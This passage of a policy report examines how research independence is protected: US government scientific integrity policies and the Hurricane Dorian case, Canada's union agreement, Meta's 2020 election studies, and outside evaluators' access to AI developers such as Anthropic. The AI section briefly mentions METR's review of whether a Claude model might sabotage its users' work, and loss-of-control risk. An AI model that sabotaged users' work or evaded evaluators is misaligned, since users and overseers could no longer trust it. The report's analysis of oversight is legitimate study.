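Buyers would be less reliable gatekeepers than the FDA. A hospital chain may care more about the price and might have no one who can judge the results. Norvel could also run a small private test first and register only the studies it expected to pass. To discourage this, the buyer could require every seller to run a few standard tests.

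This arrangement would be much harder to copy for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of individual users, because no single user buys enough to demand a register and most would never look at one.

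## Do integrity policies stop interference? The record in government science

Government scientists can also produce findings that embarrass their employers. A biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may find that a weedkiller drifts onto neighbouring farms after a politician has promised farmers that they can use it. In 2009 President Obama told agencies to protect their scientists from political interference, and the White House science office issued guidance in December 2010. The main research agencies then adopted scientific integrity policies, written rules against such interference. Each agency writes its own policy, investigates breaches and decides how to respond, so the record since then is a good test of how well an institution polices itself.

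Both parties have interfered with government science. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* reports that in 2013 a federal judge overruled Obama's health secretary, who had refused to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The judge found her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

### What a typical policy contains

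A typical policy forbids officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political reasons. It may also let scientists review public statements about their work. At the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, researchers had a right to check and correct press releases about their research. A right to publish doesn't provide this protection, because an agency can let scientists publish a paper and still misdescribe it to reporters.

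An integrity officer advises staff, arranges training and receives complaints. The officer has usually been a career employee, who keeps the job when the president changes. EPA's *Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025) also gave the officer there a standing committee of deputies from across the agency.

Seven of the nine agencies that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed in 2019 handled complaints in much the same way, according to GAO. At NOAA the procedure worked like this:

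1. Somebody files a complaint, and the integrity officer decides whether it deserves an inquiry.
2. Investigators ask whether the accused person more likely than not broke the policy, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. Both sides read the report and may object to it in writing.
4. A senior official makes the final decision.

If the official upholds the complaint, the agency can correct the record, require training or begin ordinary disciplinary proceedings, which can end in dismissal. But it can't dismiss the political appointee who runs it, because only the president can do that.

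### The Hurricane Dorian statement

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump listed Alabama among the states it would probably hit. The weather service's Birmingham office, which was getting calls from the public, tweeted that Alabama was not in danger. Trump later showed reporters a forecast map on which somebody had extended the storm's path into Alabama with a marker pen.

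NOAA is part of the Department of Commerce. In the early hours of 6 September, Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, received a call about the dispute. *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal* (Thomas and Schwarber, 2020) reports that he later told investigators it was "pretty well implied" that he could lose his job if he disobeyed. That day NOAA released an unsigned statement that backed the president and criticised the Birmingham tweet. Jacobs and Julie Roberts, the communications director, had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham, but they released the statement with the reference still in it.

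Four people filed complaints within five days: NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean; another NOAA scientist, Carl Childs; former NOAA head Jane Lubchenco; and Congressman Paul Tonko. The integrity officer worked for the agency Jacobs ran, so she hired an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. Its panel reached three findings.

| Allegation | Finding |
|---|---|
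| NOAA's leaders restricted forecasters' contact with the press. | No violation, because an agency needs a coordinated message in an emergency |
| Nobody let the Birmingham forecasters review the statement. | Jacobs and Roberts violated the policy. |
| Commerce officials drove the statement, which wrongly criticised the forecasters. | Jacobs and Roberts violated the policy. |

Tonko (2020) objected to the first finding because he saw no evidence that the restrictions had helped public safety. Jacobs objected to the other two. He argued that the policy protected research, that a tweet was far removed from research, and that nobody had suppressed or altered a scientific finding. He also thought it impractical to let scientists review every statement that mentioned their work. He had a reasonable point about the wording, since the policy did not explicitly mention agency statements and the panel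 had to reason from the rule on press releases. But the forecasters had used their scientific judgement to tell people whether a hurricane was coming, which was a finding the public badly needed.

Stephen Volz, who ran NOAA's satellite division and had no direct connection with the events, made the final decision on 15 June 2020, nine months after the first complaint. In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (Volz, 2020), he accepted all three findings and held that the policy covered tweets as much as journal papers. His ten recommendations included training for senior staff, clearer rules on the right to review, and an integrity policy for the Department of Commerce, but no penalties. McLean was disappointed, and wrote that integrity includes "knowing when to say no" and being prepared to leave.

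The policy applied only to people at NOAA, so it did not cover the officials who had put pressure on Jacobs. The panel could not interview several officials who were heavily involved. That July, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that the department had led a flawed process that discounted NOAA's role, but inspectors general can only recommend discipline.

### What happened to the people involved

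Roberts had moved to another part of the Commerce Department in December 2019, before the panel reported. Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA permanently during the inquiry, but the Senate didn't confirm him in that term. Trump nominated him again in 2025. At his confirmation hearing, Jacobs said he would handle a similar situation differently (Eos' *Sharpiegate Scientist Takes the Helm at NOAA*). The committee's top Democrat supported him (Bloomberg Government's *Panel Approves Sharpiegate Climate Agency Chief Nomination* (2025)), and in October the Senate confirmed him in a single vote on 107 nominees (The Hill's *‘Sharpiegate’ meteorologist confirmed as NOAA chief*). The violation did not keep him from the job, but the vote doesn't mean that senators thought it was trivial, because some of his critics preferred an experienced atmospheric scientist to whoever else Trump might choose.

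Less than a week before the committee's vote, NOAA put Volz and Jeff Dillen, the lawyer who had led the inquiry with him, on leave. A spokesperson said that Dillen faced a performance review and that Volz's leave was for an unrelated matter. Freedman, in *Two senior NOAA officials were just placed on leave*, could not establish the reasons and allowed that the timing might be a coincidence. Volz was still on leave in June 2026, according to Mongabay's *Fisheries and climate research would be hit hard in Trump’s proposed budget* (2026). Even if NOAA's explanation is true, the next official who has to rule on a complaint against the head of the agency will probably remember that these two were put on leave.

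### What auditors and inspectors found

Most interference is much harder to see than the Dorian dispute, which millions of people saw as it happened, so agencies have to look for it. In *Scientific Integrity Policies* (2019), GAO found that all nine agencies it reviewed had suitable written principles but that some had done little to implement them. It made ten recommendations to six agencies. Federal Times reported in *Are agencies doing enough to ensure integrity in science* (2019) that the Department of Energy and NASA had no documented procedure for dealing with violations. Most of the nine agencies had not taken steps to evaluate whether their policies worked.

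Scientists at the Department of the Interior also filed few complaints, and the department had upheld none since 2015, according to an advocacy group's count in SEJ's *Scientific Integrity Policies Now Dead Letters* (2019). The low number could mean that there was little interference or that scientists had given up on the procedure.

A survey by the EPA's inspector general, published in 2020, suggests that some employees had given up on reporting violations. About 4,300 employees answered, or 23.5% of those who received it. Nearly 400 said they had experienced a possible violation and not reported it, often because they feared retaliation or believed reporting would make no difference. Of those who felt able to judge each question, 56% (1,025 of 1,842) were satisfied with how the agency carried out its scientific integrity policy overall, but 59% (1,425 of 2,402) were dissatisfied with its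 culture of scientific integrity.

The inspector general's later investigations found that such fears had some basis:

- In 2018 senior officials changed or left out parts of scientific documents on dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift and damage other crops, before the EPA extended its approval. Staff scientists felt unable to raise their concerns.
- In January 2021, after last-minute intervention by political appointees, the EPA published an assessment of the chemical PFBS that gave a range of toxicity values where its scientists had settled on single ones. The new administration withdrew it within weeks.
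- Managers retaliated against three scientists who had disagreed with them about the risks of new chemicals, according to findings that the inspector general released in 2024.

The EPA had one of the stronger policies and an experienced integrity officer throughout this period. The policy may have prevented other cases that nobody heard about, but it didn't prevent these. Unlike an integrity officer, an inspector general has a legal right to the agency's documents and a duty to report to Congress. But the president can dismiss inspectors general as well, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the EPA's along with more than a dozen others.

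Broader surveys of federal scientists are less reliable. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns for integrity policies, wrote to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies and received 4,211 replies, a response rate of about 7%. Around half of those who replied said that political interests hindered their agency's ability to base decisions on science. If everyone who did not reply disagreed, the true share would be about 3%, and if they all agreed it would be about 97%. Scientists with a grievance had more reason to reply, but frightened scientists had a reason not to. The survey therefore shows that at least 2,000 scientists had this concern, but it is very weak evidence of how common the concern was.

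### Four changes of direction in 16 years

A president can create integrity policies with a memorandum and remove them the same way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 to 2012 | Obama orders protection for scientists, and agencies adopt their first policies. |
| January 2021 | President Biden's memorandum orders a review of the policies and tells agencies to appoint integrity officers. |
| January 2022 | A task force of federal officials reports on the policies' weaknesses. |
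| 2023 to January 2025 | Agencies write stronger policies on a common model. The EPA issues its version four days before Biden leaves office. |
| May 2025 | Trump orders agencies back to the policies of 19 January 2021. |
| August 2025 | The EPA replaces its new policy with the one from 2012. |

The 2022 task force concluded that violations were few compared with the amount of science the government does, but that those involving senior officials did the most harm and were the hardest to deal with. The Dorian case fits this pattern. The task force wanted consistent policies across the government, more openness about complaints, and rules that also bound political appointees and officials who use science without producing it.

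Trump withdrew those rules soon after some agencies finished writing them. *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* (Bravender and Reilly, 2025) reports that the EPA's policy had disappeared from its website seven months after the agency issued it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) records that the agency returned to the older version. Francesca Grifo, the agency's scientific integrity official for nearly 12 years, had resigned a month earlier (Bravender, 2025, *EPA's scientific integrity official resigns*).

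### The "Gold Standard Science" order

The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, Trump's executive order of May 2025, accuses the previous administration of politicising science and sets out nine principles. They include reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, and acceptance of negative results, and few scientists would object to them. The order also tells agencies to publish the data and models behind findings that influence important decisions, unless law or confidentiality prevents it. That could help outsiders discover a result that an agency had played down. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the order as a direct response to unreliable research (*Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, 2025).

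But the order changes who enforces the rules. In each agency, a senior appointee, normally chosen by the president, runs the process for judging violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline, and may consult scientists but doesn't have to. Unless a law provides otherwise, the agency can't use any other process. A NOAA forecaster who wanted to complain about a political appointee would therefore have to take the complaint to another political appointee.

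The order's definition of scientific misconduct is also too narrow to cover most of what integrity policies were meant to stop. It includes inventing or distorting data and copying other people's work, but not quietly blocking an accurate paper. The order does tell agencies to protect employees from attempts to prevent consideration of "alternative scientific opinions", which might help the blocked paper's author. But FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, points out that the order contains nothing about political interference before a finding is released.

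The Department of Justice's *Scientific Integrity Policy*, which took effect in September 2025, shows how an agency can apply the order. The policy is fairly protective on paper. It bars anyone from suppressing, delaying or altering findings "for inappropriate purposes", and it lets scientists comment on department statements that represent their scientific opinion. But the right to comment is weaker than a right to correct, a senior appointee oversees complaints, and the first paragraph states that the policy creates no rights enforceable in court.

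### The position in 2026

Some agencies have changed more than others. Daniel (2025) found that agencies' first plans under the order mostly continued what they were already doing. The health department says in its September report (HHS, 2026) that it updated its integrity policy this year to encourage researchers to register their study plans in advance and report all results, including negative ones. If managers follow the policy, unwelcome results would be harder to suppress.

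Other agencies seem to have lost important protections. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists checked agency websites for *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (2026). The restored policies at NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology no longer explained what happens after a complaint, and the science foundation's didn't mention an integrity officer. The Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Transportation had removed their policies from the usual web addresses. Scientists who can't find these policies can't use them, even if the policies remain in force. The FDA and NIH belong to the health department, which still has a policy.

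The EPA has changed most. It closed its research office and moved some of the staff to a smaller one inside the administrator's office. In March 2026 the new office told staff that work on government agencies' scientific needs "must be supported by appropriate political leadership", so there would be "no surprises" (Bogardus and Borst, 2026, *EPA sets 'no surprises' science policy, reassigns researchers*). The EPA replied that clear procedures would help it work with other offices and communicate its results. A retired senior official thought the rules for clearing finished papers looked much like the old ones. The requirement for political support is more worrying, because it applies before a study starts, when a refusal leaves the least evidence. In June an EPA official acknowledged that the administration's priorities influence the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts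 are swayed by administration priorities, official says*).

An elected government may choose which problems its scientists work on, and voters might reasonably expect it to. A minister who moves money from air pollution research to water pollution research hasn't falsified anything. But officials who approve only studies whose results they expect to like can avoid unwelcome findings without censoring any papers. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists 11 activities, including a new research office and an AI project that tracks farming practices, but none that deals with complaints of interference. The agency was still developing its training and ways to measure whether the policy works.

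Federal scientists are also losing job security. In July 2025 the EPA put 139 employees on leave after they signed a letter criticising the administration, and accused them of undermining its agenda (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership*, 2025). In June 2026 Trump signed an order that makes about 8,000 federal workers, including some epidemiologists and toxicologists, much easier to dismiss. The administration says it needs to be able to remove people for misconduct or poor performance and denies that it will apply a political test. The order faces at least three legal challenges (Vergano, *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*, 2026). If the order survives, these scientists will be almost as easy to dismiss as company researchers employed at will.

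### Putting the rules in a statute

The proposed *Scientific Integrity Act* (2025) would require agencies that fund, conduct or oversee research to have policies against suppressing findings. Tonko, one of the Dorian complainants, has promoted it for years, and Senator Brian Schatz introduced a Senate version in spring 2026. The main argument for it, based on the history above, is that a president who disliked the rules would have to persuade Congress to repeal them and couldn't simply tell agencies to go back to an older version.

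The Act might not have changed the outcome of the Dorian case. NOAA already had a policy, and an outside panel applied it and found violations. The process failed at the penalty stage, and a president who is pleased with an official's conduct is unlikely to punish it, whatever the law requires. The bill appears to leave most enforcement to the agencies and doesn't seem to let a scientist sue when an agency blocks her work. It would do more for scientists at agencies that no longer have a policy. Congress has not passed the bill, and like the AI whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January 2027.

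### Canada's collective agreement

Canadian government scientists got their protection from a union contract. Under Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015, departments made scientists get approval before they spoke to reporters, and approval often came too late or not at all. In 2011 the fisheries department stopped Kristi Miller from giving interviews about her study of dying salmon, although *Science* had already published it. She had the right to publish her results but could not explain them to the public. The Norvel researcher's clause would have let her explain them.

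The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, the scientists' union, made the issue part of its pay negotiations. In December 2016 it agreed terms with the government that gave scientists "the right to express themselves on science and their research" without being official spokespeople, as long as they followed the public service's code of ethics. This right is in the collective agreement, so if a department violates it, the union can take the case to an independent labour board whose decision binds the government. A new prime minister can't withdraw the right with a memorandum, though Parliament could override it.

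The union surveyed its scientists before and after.

| | June 2013 | Mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| Replies | 4,069 of 15,398 (26%) | 3,025 of 16,377 (18%) |

The improvement is large, and a change in who replied probably doesn't explain all of it. But the agreement probably didn't cause most of it either. Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the October 2015 election after promising to let scientists speak, and ministers lifted the restrictions within days of taking office, more than a year before the agreement. The agreement had been in place for only a few months by the second survey. More than half of those who replied still felt unable to speak freely, so managers seem to have kept habits that the previous government encouraged.

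The agreement would be most useful under a government that wanted to silence scientists again, but the Liberals won the next three elections, so nobody knows yet whether it would hold. It is better designed than the American policies because scientists can enforce it outside their department and the employer can't rewrite it alone. Staff at DeepMind could ask for the same wording if they win union recognition and Google agrees to bargain over it.

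### What a company could copy

The right to review public statements would fill a gap in the safeguards proposed for Norvel. Suppose that during the 60-day wait, Norvel's sales team tells a hospital chain that its own research found the chatbot safe for patients of every background. The researcher knows her study found the opposite, but her clause doesn't let her say so yet. She could prevent this if she had the right to correct any statement that relies on her study before Norvel releases it. Giving the researcher one working day to reply and excluding statements that don't refer to particular research would easily answer Jacobs's worry about practicality.

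NOAA also accepted complaints from outsiders, including a congressman. Norvel could likewise let a hospital or a former employee start an inquiry, because a company's own staff have the most to lose from speaking up.

A company's integrity policy should reach further than NOAA's, which didn't bind the department above Jacobs that pressured him. Pressure on an AI researcher may come from a parent company, such as Google in DeepMind's case, or from a large investor, and a policy that binds only the research division would cover neither. Norvel's parent would also have to sign the policy and agree to let investigators interview its executives. The final decision should go to someone Norvel can't later put on leave.

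Even then, a company researcher would have less support than the Birmingham forecasters did. Works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States, so an agency can't use copyright to block a paper. Journalists can request an agency's records, and Congress can hold hearings. The Constitution gives public employees some protection when they speak as citizens, though much less when they speak as part of their jobs, and it doesn't restrict private employers. Most federal scientists still can't be fired without a stated reason and a chance to appeal. Integrity policies failed to stop serious interference even alongside these protections, so they would probably do less at a company that copied only the policies.

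Commercial pressure threatens research independence more than political pressure in some ways and less in others. Politicians tend to interfere in a few contested subjects, such as climate change and pesticides, and voters can replace them. A company's interest in selling its product continues regardless of elections and affects every study of that product's faults. But a company can lose business when customers stop believing its research. A hospital chain can switch to another developer, whereas Alabama's residents had no other national weather service.

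## Can outsiders publish what a company would rather withhold?

A company that wants people to believe a study of its product can agree to give outside researchers access to its records. Unlike the Norvel researcher, these outsiders keep their jobs whatever they find, and they see records that a university scientist with an ordinary account cannot. But the company decides whom to admit and what to show them. Meta tried this with academics in 2020, and the leading AI developers were negotiating similar arrangements with evaluators of their models in autumn 2026.

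### Meta's studies of the 2020 election

Before the 2020 American presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let academics study how its platforms affected voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the team and selected 15 more academics, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta's researchers worked alongside them and handled the raw data.

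The academics had the final say over the analysis and text of their papers. Meta could object if a paper would expose users' private information or break the law, but not because it disliked the result. Facebook (2020) also promised that the team would record its plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in free-to-read journals, and experiment only on users who had explicitly agreed. Other researchers would get data with identifying details removed to check the work. Meta did not pay the academics (Meta, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, 2023). Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the whole project and comment on it publicly.

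In the first papers, published in July 2023, changing people's feeds for about three months did not make them less polarised, and removing reshared posts left them knowing less about politics. Allcott and Gentzkow later found in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) that people who stopped using the platforms before the vote took less part in politics, mainly online.

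Wagner thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy but did not want other companies to copy the arrangement. He wrote in *Science* that the academics had "independence by permission" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Meta helped shape the questions, the methods and the order of work. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show only small effects, and pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner told a reporter that one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring and so discourage regulation (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*). Even so, he found that Meta had mostly kept its promises (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*).

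A company can honor outsiders' right to publish and still influence their research in other ways. If Norvel let outsiders run four studies and assigned its engineers to the two most likely to favor its chatbot, the public would hear the good news first, even though nobody had altered the findings.

A later dispute concerned changes to Facebook's algorithm, which the academics did not control. One experiment compared Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found more material from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed. But around the election, Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these emergency measures had left less misinformation than usual in the ordinary feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm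 normally reduces misinformation. Meta replied that it had announced the measures publicly at the time. This answers a charge of secrecy but leaves open what the experiment would have found in an ordinary month.

Repeating the experiment would help, but outsiders can't do that without Meta, which does not appear to have offered academics similar access for the 2024 election. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies anyway, and that regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects. AI developers replace their models even faster than Meta changes its feed, so his objection probably applies even more to them.

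### What AI developers promised evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

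Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan, two people familiar with the talks said that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Stan mentions no similar movement at OpenAI.

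Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it signs off only on new firms' reports, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details. The companies' and sources' accounts may be compatible, because a company can sincerely want no say over an evaluator's conclusions and still ask for the power to cut any sentence that contains a secret. Another person with experience of such reviews told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can also be the information someone needs to judge a model's risk. In that case, a broad power to cut secrets would give the company control over much of the report. The sources were anonymous, and people often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get. But if the sources were right, the September promises had not settled who would control the text.

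Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

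OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training, but does not appear to have published contract terms. These groups will also need help from OpenAI employees, who have just seen the company dismiss three colleagues, two of whom had worked closely with outside groups.

### The terms in dispute

| Term | Known position in autumn 2026 | Risk to the evaluator's independence |
|---|---|---|
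| Approval of reports | Anthropic signs off reports by new firms; OpenAI says it does not want to approve whole reports | The company can hold out until the evaluator softens a conclusion |
| Redaction | Both companies remove confidential details | A conclusion can appear without the evidence for it |
| Notice of cuts | OpenAI lets evaluators mention large cuts; Anthropic let METR mention important ones | A vague notice tells readers very little |
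| Observers | The parties have discussed letting company staff watch evaluators at work | Employees may not speak frankly in front of a colleague |
| Work for rivals | They have also discussed a ban on working inside two companies at once | The evaluator relies more on one company and can't compare it with others |
| Payment | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR lives on donations | An evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to please |

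Anthropic's right to sign off on new evaluators' reports is the most worrying of these. A new firm may well misread an unfamiliar test, and Anthropic should point out the mistake, but it could send corrections and let the firm decide whether to accept them. New evaluators also have the least reputation to rely on in a dispute with a developer, and the developer chooses which ones to hire. Neither account makes clear whether Accenture counts as new for this purpose.

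On Wall Street, a bank's compliance officer sat in as a chaperone to stop bankers from pressuring an analyst. An observer from Norvel would have the opposite role, because they would work for the company under examination. As a compromise, observers could watch evaluators handle secret files but stay out of interviews.

The effect of the ban on working for rivals depends on whether it covers individuals or the whole organisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, all in the same month. METR could still make that kind of comparison under a ban on individuals if it found enough people, but a ban on the whole organisation might prevent it.

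Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of secrecy and uses code names for unreleased models (METR, 2026). A developer can fairly demand such precautions without controlling what a finished report says.

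When Anthropic hired Accenture, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A fund shared by several developers would at least keep an evaluator from losing its whole income if it offended one of them. A legislature could go further by requiring audits and taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

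### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the first major test of these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which evaluates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The pace matters for oversight because a company that builds each model faster leaves less time to examine it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than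 METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of their evidence was an index that combines the results of many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
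| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and called that figure substantially uncertain.

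METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing information. METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the removed information. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

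Anthropic left METR's conclusion alone, but cutting the evidence behind a conclusion can still mislead readers. To use invented numbers, suppose METR had ten equally good pieces of evidence. The four it could publish pointed to a speed-up of 1.5 times, and the six that Anthropic cut pointed to 2.3. METR would report an average of about 2, but anyone who checked the published evidence would get 1.5 and might think METR had exaggerated. Cutting the evidence against a weak conclusion could make it look well supported.

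METR's verdict is harder to rely on because, by its own account, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that the science of losing control of AI is too young for readers to trust verdicts based on evidence they can't see. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger, so she wants companies to publish the evidence and let others argue about it. METR acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

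### Did METR publish anything unwelcome?

METR did so in a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. Brinsa recounts that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

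METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

METR was willing to correct Anthropic in public on a point that changes the impression readers get. But it calculated the 1.97 from figures in the private report, which Anthropic had the right to redact, so readers saw that number partly because Anthropic did not redact it.

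The notice about redactions was also useful because readers could compare it with METR's earlier ones. In the four-company pilot, METR said that, apart from cuts marked in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and published a synopsis of what Anthropic had cut. The comparison shows that METR's November assessment lost far more of its evidence. But METR has not always checked whether withholding was justified. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, METR said it had not reviewed whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

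Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had answered no in September, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has a policy of disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't remove. The November reviews weaken the charge that METR is too friendly to disagree with Anthropic, but they don't show that METR has power Anthropic can't take back. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that in early September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Anthropic could decline a METR review next year, so Wagner's phrase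 about Meta fits this arrangement too.

### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She said the material was highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the cuts make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

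Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that commercial sensitivity can justify withholding material from publication, but argued that it does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

That last charge is hard to assess because Anthropic's explanation, one sentence about accelerating other developers, fits two motives. If a competitor learned how Anthropic speeds up its research, Anthropic would lose some of its commercial lead. The whole industry might also move faster, which Amodei has publicly argued is dangerous. Readers can't tell which of these concerns explains any particular cut.

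### Labelling the cuts

In its October announcement, Anthropic distinguished information that could help malicious people from commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. Its contracts with evaluators could apply that distinction to every redaction.

1. The company labels each cut "security", "commercial" or both, and the evaluator states whether it agrees.
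2. The evaluator may say whether the missing evidence made the risk look higher or lower, and roughly how much it mattered.
3. Before removing a number, the company offers a range or a rounded figure in its place.
4. Each cut has an end date. A commercial secret might stay out for a year, and a security flaw until engineers repair it.
5. Somebody independent of both sides reads the full version and reports whether the labels are honest.

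Suppose an evaluator finishes a report on Norvel's chatbot, and Norvel objects to three passages.

| Norvel wants to remove | What readers would see | When the passage returns |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase that makes the chatbot recommend a double dose of a heart drug | "Security: a phrase that produces dangerous advice. We agree with this cut." | After the repair, within 30 days |
| The exact computing power used in training | "Commercial: replaced with a range. It had little effect on our conclusion." | After a year |
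| The rate of dangerous advice to patients who write poor English | The rate itself, because test results on a product in use are not a permitted ground | Norvel can't remove it |

The labels alone wouldn't stop Norvel from calling an embarrassing number a security risk, so the independent reader is needed. The second term also has a drawback, since a competitor might learn something from the direction of the evidence. METR had difficulty describing some cuts, which suggests that a few descriptions would have to stay vague. An evaluator could still publish how many were vague, so that readers would notice if the number grew from one report to the next.

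Some cuts would carry both labels, as Anthropic's probably should. The best test for these is to offer the material to someone who can't use it to compete. Byrne's committee doesn't build AI models, so showing it the full report in confidence would speed up a rival only if somebody leaked it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need to explain why a secure reading room would not deal with that risk.
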